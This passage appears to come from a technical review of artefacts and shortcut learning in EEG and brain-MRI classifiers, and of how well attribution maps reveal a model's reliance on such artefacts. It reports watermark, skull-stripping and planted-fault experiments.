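Kessler and colleagues compared 2,592 cleaning pipelines and found that artefact correction generally lowered decoding accuracy, not only in the two experiments where eye or muscle activity clearly varied with the label. EEGNet was more accurate on data with no preprocessing than with the average pipeline. They warn that a model may gain this accuracy but lose validity.

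One of their checks was whether simple classifiers could tell the conditions apart before the stimulus appeared, a test that doesn't depend on how accurate a decoder ought to be. With some pipelines they could, which no brain response to the stimulus can explain. Artefact rejection tended to make this early decoding less common. The filters probably contributed to it as well, because they can smear a signal backwards in time.

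Bomatter, Paillard and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning of brain-specific biomarkers from EEG*, asked a similar question about predicting a person's age and sex from more than 2,600 recordings. They first used a program called autoreject to repair or discard channels and segments with very large disturbances, such as those from loose electrodes. This raised $R^2$ (the share of the variation in age that a model accounts for) by 0.151 on average. They then used ICA to remove eye, muscle and heart activity, which lowered $R^2$ by 0.036. For sex, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.071 after autoreject and then fell by 0.047 after ICA.

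The second-stage loss suggests that the body signals were informative, and Bomatter and colleagues tested this by training models only on the components that ICA had removed. Nearly all of these models predicted age and sex better than chance, but far less well than models trained on the cleaned EEG. One of the two datasets also included recordings from separate sensors for the eyes, the heart and a jaw muscle, and models trained on these gave much the same result. Adding these recordings to the EEG did not consistently improve predictions, probably because the EEG already contained what the sensors measured.

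Some researchers leave artefacts in the data because a model might need them to cancel noise, as in the suppressor argument. Bomatter and colleagues reply that if this were the main benefit, autoreject should have lowered performance, but it raised it. This reply is weaker than it looks because a loose electrode produces noise that appears nowhere else, so a model can't use it to clean up other channels, whereas an electrode near the eye is very useful for doing so. Their models of the removed signals are better evidence, because those signals predicted age and sex on their own.

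Heart activity can also reveal a person's sex. Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, trained a small network to predict sex from the EEG recordings of 1,140 patients and found that heart activity influenced its decisions. Removing heart and eye components with ICA lowered balanced accuracy from 78% to 74% on 142 new patients, so the artefacts accounted for only a small part of the performance. A single channel recording the heart directly gave 58%, which was not clearly better than guessing.

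Cleaning can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method. In *Automated Artifact Removal in EEG Age Prediction*, Hajhassani, Graignic and colleagues (2026) compared nine automatic cleaning methods, training three kinds of network on one collection of recordings and testing them on three others. Without cleaning, the average error was 10.04 years. GEDAI reduced the error by 0.77 years, and the team's own variant of it, which edits only the worst parts of a recording, reduced it by 0.64. The other seven methods, including autoreject and one based on ICA, increased it by an average of 0.22 years.

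Autoreject helped in one study, hurt in another and made little difference in a third. Differences in the data may partly explain this. Kessler and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person, so discarding trials left each decoder with less training data, while the hospital recordings in Bomatter and colleagues' study had more serious faults to repair. Cleaning can remove noise, a shortcut, brain activity and training examples at once, and the change in accuracy is the sum of these effects. If reducing noise adds five points and removing a shortcut subtracts four, accuracy rises by one point and the model's reliance on the shortcut goes unnoticed.

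### Preprocessing that creates the cue

Cleaning can also add something for a model to use. Researchers commonly skull-strip brain MRI scans, using software to delete everything outside the brain and leave the brain on a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examined how this step affects networks that detect Alzheimer's disease.

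They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex, and kept all of a person's scans in the same set. They trained the same network design on eight versions of the scans, half of which were skull-stripped. In some versions, they also turned every point black or white depending on whether its brightness passed a threshold, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes.

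| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on normal scans by about ten points, and removing the grey levels afterwards lowered it very little. In the LRP maps, relevance was concentrated along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks were using the outline created by skull-stripping, which they call a Clever Hans effect.

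The experiment is good evidence that outlines and other shapes are enough to reach this accuracy. It is less clear that using them is a shortcut. The sharp edge is artificial, but it traces the real shape of the patient's brain, which Alzheimer's disease shrinks. Even without skull-stripping, the black-and-white scans of the whole head came within four points of the best result, so the skull-stripping software may mostly have made a real sign of disease easier to read. A rule based on these shapes could still fail in a memory clinic, where doctors have to distinguish Alzheimer's from other conditions that shrink the brain. The experiment cannot test for that failure because it compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy people.

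The table also doesn't show what the network trained on normal skull-stripped scans was using, because each figure comes from networks trained on the corresponding version of the scans. Even if a network can perform the task without grey levels, it may still use them when they are available.

### When removal takes brain signal with it

Artefacts and brain activity overlap in frequency and on the scalp, so a method that removes one usually removes some of the other. Hajhassani and colleagues point out that when accuracy falls after cleaning, it is impossible to tell whether the lost information came from the brain or from an artefact. The same doubt applies to the four points that Jochmann and colleagues lost with ICA.

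One remedy is to measure the damage on signals where the answer is known. *Beyond Reconstruction* describes tests in which researchers add a recorded artefact $a$ to a clean EEG signal $x$, run a cleaning network on the sum, and look at what it took out:

$$y = x + a, \qquad \hat a = y - \hat x$$

Here $\hat x$ is the cleaned signal and $\hat a$ the removed part. If $\hat a$ resembles the clean EEG, the network has deleted brain activity, and if $\hat a$ is much smaller than $a$, it has left some of the artefact behind. Two networks with the same overall error can differ in which mistake they make. The networks that scored better on the full set of tests also tended to preserve more of the information needed to decode imagined movements. But in real recordings $x$ and $a$ are unknown, and a network may behave differently.

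Researchers can examine the removed part of a signal even without a known answer. In Bomatter and colleagues' data, the alpha peak was clearly visible in the cleaned EEG but absent from the components that ICA removed, so stray alpha activity probably contributed little to those components' predictive value. The separate eye and jaw sensors did show alpha peaks, so predictions from them may partly reflect brain activity.

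Another remedy is to leave the EEG as it is and account for the artefact statistically. Yao, De Swaef and colleagues (2024), in *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos*, showed 19 people two overlapping videos, each of one person performing, and decoded which performer they were watching. The decoder looked for EEG activity that followed that performer's movements. The participants' eyes followed those movements too, so the team recorded eye position and used a form of partial correlation. With $x$ as the EEG, $y$ as the performer's motion and $z$ as the eye movement, the simplest version is

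$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the EEG and the motion correlate at 0.30 and each correlates with eye movement at 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for eye movement is 0.07, and eye movement would account for most of the link. Yao and colleagues found instead that eye movements were not the main source of their decoder's success. Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of the eye movements that the sensors captured.

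The experiment's design had also reduced the problem. The two performers were in the same place on the screen, so where a participant looked revealed little about the label. Each pair of videos appeared twice, with participants watching the other performer the second time, so the pictures were identical for both labels.

Changing the experiment can avoid the need to edit the signal. Bibián and colleagues, for example, asked people to keep their eyes and heads still while reaching. But this doesn't guarantee that the brain signal is preserved. Ofner and colleagues point out that the study's analysis also subtracted the average of the electrodes over the movement areas from each of those electrodes. Slow brain signals spread widely, so this step could have cancelled the activity the decoder needed. In their own work, Ofner and colleagues had participants look at a fixed cross and make single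 movements without targets. They later decoded attempted movements in people with spinal cord injuries, using a task that did not involve moving the hands, head or eyes.

### When the altered signal looks like nothing in the training data

A network's response to a strange input may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out tumour-free patches of a brain MRI scan, and a network trained to detect tumours changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone measuring the importance of those patches this way would have wrongly concluded that they held evidence of a tumour.

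The error has a direction, which makes it measurable. Let $p_c$ be the share of unaltered inputs that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of altered ones. The bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If the network classifies half of the original scans and 90% of the altered ones as healthy, the bias is 0.37. If the two shares are equal, the bias is zero.

The sleep results in the spectral audit need this check. The five networks scored between 50.0% and 51.1% on flattened signals, which is what a network would score if it gave nearly every segment the same answer. That answer may be "wake", because the slope is normally steeper in sleep than in wakefulness and the networks may treat a signal with no slope as extreme wakefulness. If so, the networks are sensitive to the slope, but the loss of 43 points measures their reaction to a value that was absent from their training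 data, and is not a reliable estimate of how much of their accuracy came from the slope. Exchanging slopes at random between wake and sleep segments would break the link between slope and label while keeping every slope within its natural range.

Bindra and Panwar have evidence that flattening is not destructive in general, since networks that distinguished sleep stages N2 and N3 did about as well on flattened signals as on the originals. Their results for electrocardiograms are harder to defend. Three networks that detected abnormal heart recordings fell from about 86% to between 51% and 54%, and they still lost about 30 points after matching for age and sex. But the sharp spike of each heartbeat produces much of an electrocardiogram's spectrum, and the fitted slope described these spectra poorly, with a median $R^2$ of 0.273. Flattening probably distorted the heartbeats that doctors read,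 along with any background slope.

Altered signals are unfamiliar to a network trained only on the originals, but retraining the network on altered signals removes this problem. Jochmann and colleagues used retraining to test which kind of information reveals a person's sex. They shuffled the time points within each segment, which destroys the waveforms but keeps the pattern across the scalp at each moment. New networks trained on the shuffled signals reached 68% accuracy. When they instead shifted each electrode's signal by a random amount of up to 200 milliseconds, which keeps the waveforms but disrupts the scalp pattern, accuracy was 61% and no longer clearly above chance.

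As with the retrained fist models, though, a new network may not use the same information as the original. Bindra and Panwar trained some classifiers on flattened data, and these recovered useful information in some tasks, so flattening leaves something to learn. But those classifiers worked from spectra, so the result can't confirm how the networks audited on full recordings made their decisions.

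Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. They adjust the network's output scores with a simple linear formula, fitted so that the answer for an altered input matches the answer for the original. This improved the attributions they tested, but it is risky when the aim is to find shortcuts. If a watermark had produced the original answer, the formula would be fitted to restore that answer after the watermark was removed, which could hide part of the network's reliance on it.

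### Choosing what to change

Every intervention starts from a suspicion about which cue a network is using. Bindra and Panwar could test for the slope because neuroscientists had studied it for years, and Tinauer and colleagues began with the hypothesis that skull-stripping was giving networks an unintended cue. Sham controls, retraining and matching make the result of a test more trustworthy, but they do not identify which cues to test. Matching, for example, balances only the characteristics that someone thought to record.

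Broad edits reduce the need to guess precisely what the model relies on. Shuffling the time points tests every waveform at once, and training on everything that ICA removed tests for eye, muscle and heart artefacts together. Bindra and Panwar also recommend running their audit routinely, even when no one suspects the slope. The audit requires no retraining, so it takes little compute compared with building the model.

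Passing a routine test still rules out only the fault the test was designed to find. The imagined-fist networks passed the spectral audit with almost no loss, on recordings that seem to come from the same public collection as those in the fist study. Looking left and looking right shift the voltages at the sides of the forehead in opposite directions. That difference lies mainly in the phases of the waves, which the audit preserves, so a network that decoded glances could have passed as easily as one that decoded imagined movement.

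## Does a highlighted artefact show that the model relies on it?

An analyst who sees a watermark highlighted in an attribution map usually doesn't know how much of the model's accuracy depends on it, and so has nothing to check the map against. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues created a case where this was known. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same photographs of cats and dogs, varying only how a watermark was related to the label. Their results are strong evidence that a model may not rely on a highlighted artefact, but weaker evidence that attribution maps contain no information about reliance.

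### What each view predicts

The team prepared three versions of the photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the last version none did. The team trained models on each version and tested them all on the same watermarked images.

People who read attribution maps directly expect only confounded models to give the watermark high attributions. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) applies this reasoning to a cautious form of LRP, which makes maps from many slightly different versions of a network and keeps the relevance that nearly all of them share. A watermark in a horse photograph still had high relevance under this method, and the paper treats this as confirmation of a Clever Hans effect.

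If the suppressor argument is right, the watermark should get high attributions in the balanced models too, because it is translucent and a model may use it to infer the picture underneath. Clark and colleagues also considered two explanations that don't involve the label. The maps might highlight anything new to the model, or anything that stands out in the image.

| Why the map highlights the watermark | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models that never saw it |
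|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts the label | High | Low | Low |
| The model uses it to cancel noise | High | High, perhaps slightly lower | Low |
| It is new to the model | Low | Low | High |
| It stands out in the image | High | High | High |

Researchers who test the attribution method first would expect the pattern to vary between methods. Those who prefer interventions would expect the confounded models to be less accurate once the watermark stops predicting the label.

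### The watermark experiment

The dataset had 4,800 cat images and 4,800 dog images, each 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a pale logo with a line of text near the top, covering about 12% of the image. For each version, the team trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five data splits and five sets of starting weights. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks |
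|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 on the confounded test data to 0.79 on the balanced data, where the watermark no longer predicted the label, so the models relied on the watermark. They also used the animals, since a model that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded data and 0.50 on the balanced data.

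The team then tested five attribution methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), deconvolution (a close relative of Guided Backprop), LRP with the epsilon rule, and LRP with the αβ rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they included a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, and the brightness of the image.

They ignored the signs of the scores and calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

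$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average size of the scores in the watermarked area}}{\text{average size of the scores in the whole image}}$$

An RIW of 1 means that the area gets no more than its share. With an RIW of 2, the watermark's 12% of the pixels receive 24% of the total attribution. These are the averages for watermarked cats and dogs together:

| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models that never saw it |
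|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On the same images without the watermark, the RIW was between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of model. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether a model was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

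Of the four explanations, visual salience fits best. The watermark's ability to predict the label can't be the main reason, because the balanced models highlighted the watermark nearly as much as the confounded ones. If noise cancelling or novelty were the main reason, at least one kind of model would have had a low score, but none did. Clark and colleagues don't dismiss the other explanations completely, because confounded training raised the scores slightly and novelty raised them more.

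This also weakens the argument from the cautious form of LRP. If a conspicuous watermark receives relevance in almost any network, it will receive relevance in nearly all versions of one network, whether or not they rely on it.

### Bright pixels and sharp edges

The watermark both brightened the image and added edges, so the team reversed the colour code to separate the two effects, making 0 the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and models trained on them performed about as well as before.

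With the reversed code, the watermark lowered the RIW for Gradient SHAP and for LRP with the epsilon rule. For integrated gradients, it lowered the RIW in the confounded and balanced models and made no visible difference in the others. Deconvolution, the Laplace filter and LRP with the αβ rule still gave the watermark more than its share.

Gradient times input shows how this can happen. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness. The score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the brightness scale is reversed, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and the slope is −0.5, so the score is −0.05. The picture and the decision are the same, but the score is now negative and a ninth of the size.

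Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had demonstrated a similar problem with two networks for handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the second network's bias terms to cancel the shift:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

Here $w$ is a neuron's weight vector, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are its biases in the two networks, and $m$ is the shift. The networks gave identical outputs and gradient maps for every digit. Their maps from gradient times input and LRP differed. Integrated gradients also gave different maps with a baseline of zero, but the same maps with a black image as the baseline.

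"Salience" therefore covers two effects, because some methods respond mainly to large input values and others to edges. A person would find the watermark equally easy to see in both colour codes, so its visibility cannot explain the reversal.

### The lightness experiment

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used lightness as a shortcut because it has no edges of its own. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as separate hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

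The confounded models depended heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on confounded test data but 0.64 on balanced data, while models trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both. The team then measured how much attribution the lightness channel received relative to the average of the three channels.

For four of the five methods, this share rose when the team brightened a test image and fell when they darkened it, regardless of which data the model had trained on. Dark and bright pictures were equally informative about the label in the confounded training data, so a method that tracked this information should have scored them alike, but the scores followed the size of the pixel values.

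Only deconvolution showed the right pattern for detecting this shortcut. In the confounded models, it gave slightly more attribution to lightness for both darkened and brightened pictures, and it showed no such difference in the other models. However, it separated the models poorly in the watermark experiment.

### How much the averages hide

The figure of 2% to 3% understates how much the maps differed between confounded and balanced models, because it pools images with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark changes the RIW so much that any other cause can explain only a small part of the total variation. On watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the training data explain roughly 10% to 20% of the variation.

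For LRP with the αβ rule, the average RIW on watermarked cats was 2.11 in the confounded models and 1.77 in the balanced ones, with a spread of about 0.35 between images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random image from the confounded group would score higher than one from the balanced group about three times in four. A single map therefore would not clearly separate the groups, though an average over hundreds of images would.

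The models that never saw the watermark in training are also an imperfect example of a false alarm, because the watermark lowered their AUROC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. It probably pushed their predictions towards "cat", since AUROC fell most on the confounded images, where most of the watermarks were on dogs. High attributions may partly reflect this sensitivity. The balanced models are the better counterexample because the watermark barely affected their performance.

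Ignoring the signs could have hidden a larger difference. Suppose a watermark has four pixels, and positive scores count towards "dog":

| Model | Scores | Total size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | +3, +2, −1, +2 | 8 | +6 |
| Balanced | +3, −2, +1, −2 | 8 | 0 |

Both models would have the same RIW if the rest of the image had equal scores, even though the watermark favours "dog" only in the confounded model. An analyst could test for this by making maps for both classes and subtracting one from the other. In the confounded model, the watermark should count towards "dog" even in pictures of cats. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* warns that researchers commonly make maps only for the predicted class, which can mislead.

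Signed maps are a reasonable next test, but they may not work everywhere. In the fist study, the signs swapped between training runs, and anyone comparing signed maps there would first have to explain why.

Using the unmarked copy of each photograph as the baseline for integrated gradients would separate the models more reliably. Every pixel outside the watermark then gets a score of zero, and by completeness the remaining scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two copies. This sum directly measures the model's sensitivity to the watermark, but anyone who has the unmarked copy can calculate it without a map by subtracting one output from the other.

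Clark and colleagues used one small network design and the default settings of each attribution method. They accept that other designs might behave differently, and that the cat or dog may sometimes have received more attribution than the watermark. They argue that people inspecting the maps would still have noticed a region with two or three times the average attribution.

### Other comparisons between models

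An artefact's visual salience cannot explain why two models' maps of the same image differ. In the original horse study, LRP highlighted the copyright tag for only one of the two classifiers. But the classifiers worked so differently that LRP itself may have behaved differently on each.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted pictures of dogs into scenes and trained ten networks, increasing the number of scene classes with dogs from one to ten. The network trained with dogs only in bamboo-forest scenes had an accuracy on that class of 97% with the dog and 78% without it. For the network trained with dogs in all ten classes, the figures were 95% and 93%.

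GradCAM's attribution to the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy, as did TCAV's score for the dog concept. The other methods' attributions changed much less, and Guided Backprop's hardly changed at all. GradCAM was not among the five methods in the watermark experiment, so the failure there may not apply to it.

In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same with or without it. Most methods, including integrated gradients, gave the patch much more attribution than the original background in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were GradCAM and the plain gradient.

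In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) forced networks to use an artefact. They took photographs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. Nothing else in the image predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

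Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A perfect map would have put nearly all the attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% on the altered areas, which covered 40% of the image. Pixels there therefore received about 1.7 times the image's average attribution, the same ratio that several methods gave the watermark in Clark's balanced models. The two experiments used different images and versions of SHAP, but the similar ratios show that such a number means little without a comparison.

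SHAP did respond to reliance on watermarks. The watermark's share of the attribution rose with a network's accuracy during training. The share fell in another experiment, where Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, which let the networks use the birds as well. These trends were weak or noisy for most other methods and alterations.

Reliance on an artefact is even harder to see in a map when the artefact is missing from the image. In the confounded cat-and-dog data, the absence of a watermark was evidence for "cat", but maps of unmarked images showed little or nothing unusual where the watermark would have been. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an added patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. GradCAM could not highlight the patch in those images because it wasn't there. The paper's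 method instead attributes a decision to pixels in the training images, and it gave the patch more importance as the network relied on it more.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), LRP's developers also tested whether a classifier depended on a watermark that its map highlighted across a picture of a safe. They identified the 20 internal filters most relevant to the watermark and switched them off one after another. The filters helped the classifier, but it could still recognise safes without them, so it used the watermark without depending on it.

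### Brain scans and EEG

The effect of salience extends beyond photographs. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 45,000 brain MRI scans, using tasks with a known answer. In the simplest tasks, the network predicted a measurement of one brain region, which the team had corrected so that it could be predicted as little as possible from other regions. Deleting the region from the scans reduced $R^2$ almost to zero, which confirmed that the region contained the signal.

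LRP often highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. It did better on the ventricles, which are large and stand out clearly, than on low-contrast structures deep in the brain, so the team suspects it responds to contrast. GradCAM often missed the right region, while SmoothGrad found it consistently. The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, where LRP and GradCAM did better than SmoothGrad. GradCAM's good results with pasted dogs therefore don't justify trusting it on brain scans.

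Salience is a particular concern in EEG because eye movements produce such large voltages. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues reduced the risk in one way. At the input layer of LaBraM, they used a version of LRP that shares out relevance by the squared weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

The voltage does not appear in this formula, so a large signal gets no extra relevance at that step. A large signal can still produce strong activations in later layers, which may send more relevance back to the forehead.

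Their maps also differed between models tested on the same recordings, since the two successful fist models lacked the forehead pattern. Širca and colleagues likewise found frontal relevance in only some of their networks. The eye signals were equally large for every network, so their size alone cannot explain these differences.

This is evidence that the maps depend on the model, but it doesn't establish that the forehead models relied on glances. Neither team trained a matching model on recordings in which eye movements were unrelated to the label. The handwriting study by Ravishankar and colleagues has better evidence of reliance, which didn't require a map. Its decoder failed when the same letter appeared in a different box.

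A plausible suspicion about eye movements can also be wrong. In the overlapping-video experiment, attention could be decoded from gaze data at least as well as from EEG, so eye artefacts were an obvious explanation for the EEG result. But Yao and colleagues could still decode attention using only electrodes over the visual cortex, far from the eyes.

### Comparing with a clean control model

A single map cannot show whether a model relies on an artefact, but researchers still use maps to decide this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes heatmaps of a smile classifier as clearly showing that it exploits a watermark. The classifier may do so, but the watermark experiment produced similar maps for models that would not have benefited from exploiting one.

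The minimum is a comparison with a clean control model:

1. Build a training set in which the artefact is present but equally common in every class.
2. Train several models of the same design on it, and several on the original data.
3. Make maps of the same test inputs with both groups, using the same attribution method and settings.
4. Compare the average attribution on the artefact, with and without signs, and check whether the difference is larger than the variation between training runs.
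5. Measure both groups' accuracy on balanced test data.

A model trained without the artefact can be a misleading control. In the watermark experiment, the αβ version of LRP gave an average RIW of 2.0 for the confounded models and 3.0 for models trained without watermarks. An analyst comparing these two groups would have concluded that the confounded models relied on the watermark less than expected. Comparing the confounded models with the balanced models, which scored 1.7, gives a difference in the right direction.

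Several training runs are necessary because maps can vary a lot between runs. In the first study, the share of relevance at the forehead electrode AF7 ranged from 2.0% to 5.4% across the middle half of the runs. Part of this variation came from the different training methods, but someone comparing one model with one control could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models that have to use a known feature. This complements the clean control because it can reveal when an attribution method misses an artefact that the model depends on. Arends and colleagues likewise want task-specific checks before anyone relies on attribution maps of heart recordings.

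The accuracy test in the last step is the most direct evidence of reliance, and the maps add information about where in the input the artefact affects the model. Researchers who can build a balanced training set can usually build a balanced test set too. For the fist task, the existing recordings may not allow either, because the target always appeared on the side of the correct hand. Researchers would need new trials with a spoken cue or a target in the middle of the screen.

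### What would restore the stronger claim

To show that a single map can reveal reliance, researchers would need an attribution method whose scores track the measured loss of accuracy while the image stays the same. The scores would have to stay low for balanced models and for models trained without the artefact. A threshold chosen on one set of models would also have to work on new ones, for both faint and bright artefacts and in either colour code. GradCAM's results with pasted dogs come closest, but they show a trend across a group of models and don't provide a threshold that an analyst could apply to a single model.

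*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides a suitable benchmark on which to try this. It has 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, such as on an object's colour or background, and a setting that controls how strong the reliance is. Because the reliance is built in deliberately, a method that succeeded on this benchmark would still need testing on shortcuts that networks had learned on their own.

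An EEG version could add recorded eye movements to clean trials and train three groups of networks, with the direction of the eye movements matching the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of trials. All three groups would be tested on the same recordings. If forehead attributions were higher in the groups that lost more accuracy when the eye movements stopped matching the label, the size of the eye signal could not explain the difference.

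## Can attribution maps reveal an artefact nobody suspected?

Developers have to suspect an artefact before they can build a clean control model, because they must balance the artefact across the classes. They often hope that attribution maps will alert them to a fault they hadn't thought of, as happened with the copyright tags in the horse photographs.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that relied on artefacts and measured whether attribution maps or other kinds of explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't suspect it. They give the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model uses a hospital's tag.

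### Models with planted faults

The team used three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, the altered class was "pre-puberty".

They then checked that each model had learned to use the artefact, with a measure they call the spurious score:

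$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x+c) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artefact, $x+c$ is the same image with it, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $j$ is the altered class. If the model assigns 100 hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

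Three measures compare the resulting maps:

| Measure | Maps compared | Score of a useful method |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map that highlights only the artefact | High |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal models' maps of an image without the artefact | Low |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal models' maps of an image with the artefact | Low |

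The second measure represents an analyst who has never seen the artefact and looks only at images without it. If the two models' maps look alike on those images, the analyst could not detect the fault from them.

The team measured similarity with SSIM, as in the randomisation tests. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

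| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

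All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it and the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal models. The normal models' maps of tagged X-rays still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal tag-only map. For dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the tag-only map slightly better than those of faulty models did (0.76 against 0.71). In the later watermark experiment, conspicuous marks likewise received high attributions whether or not they predicted the label.

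The methods did badly on the blur even with the artefact in the image. This is probably partly because a map would have to highlight the blurred background, which is large and has few edges, to match the ideal map. But the failure may be less complete than the table suggests. In a second set of similarity scores, given in an appendix under a label that the paper does not define, the blur models score between 0.49 and 0.92.

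The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the team's scale, so the faulty and normal models' maps did differ. Comparing maps from normal models trained from different starting weights would show how much of this difference comes from the tag. In any case, an analyst usually has only one model, and so has no normal map for comparison.

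The team also tested two other kinds of explanation, including TCAV, the concept method that Madsen and colleagues applied to EEG. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included joints and bones that radiologists inspect, which a radiologist marked. When the team tested the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did poorly on the blur. When the team tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. With only a few concepts to compare, this is weak evidence that the scores were the same.

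The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a decision. When a test image had a tag, the training images that most influenced a faulty model's decision were more likely to have tags too. An analyst would still have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the influential training images had in common.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only one of two randomly chosen groups about possible artefacts. The table gives median ratings.

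| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method, and informed participants did so only with TCAV scores, which pair the artefact's name with a number.

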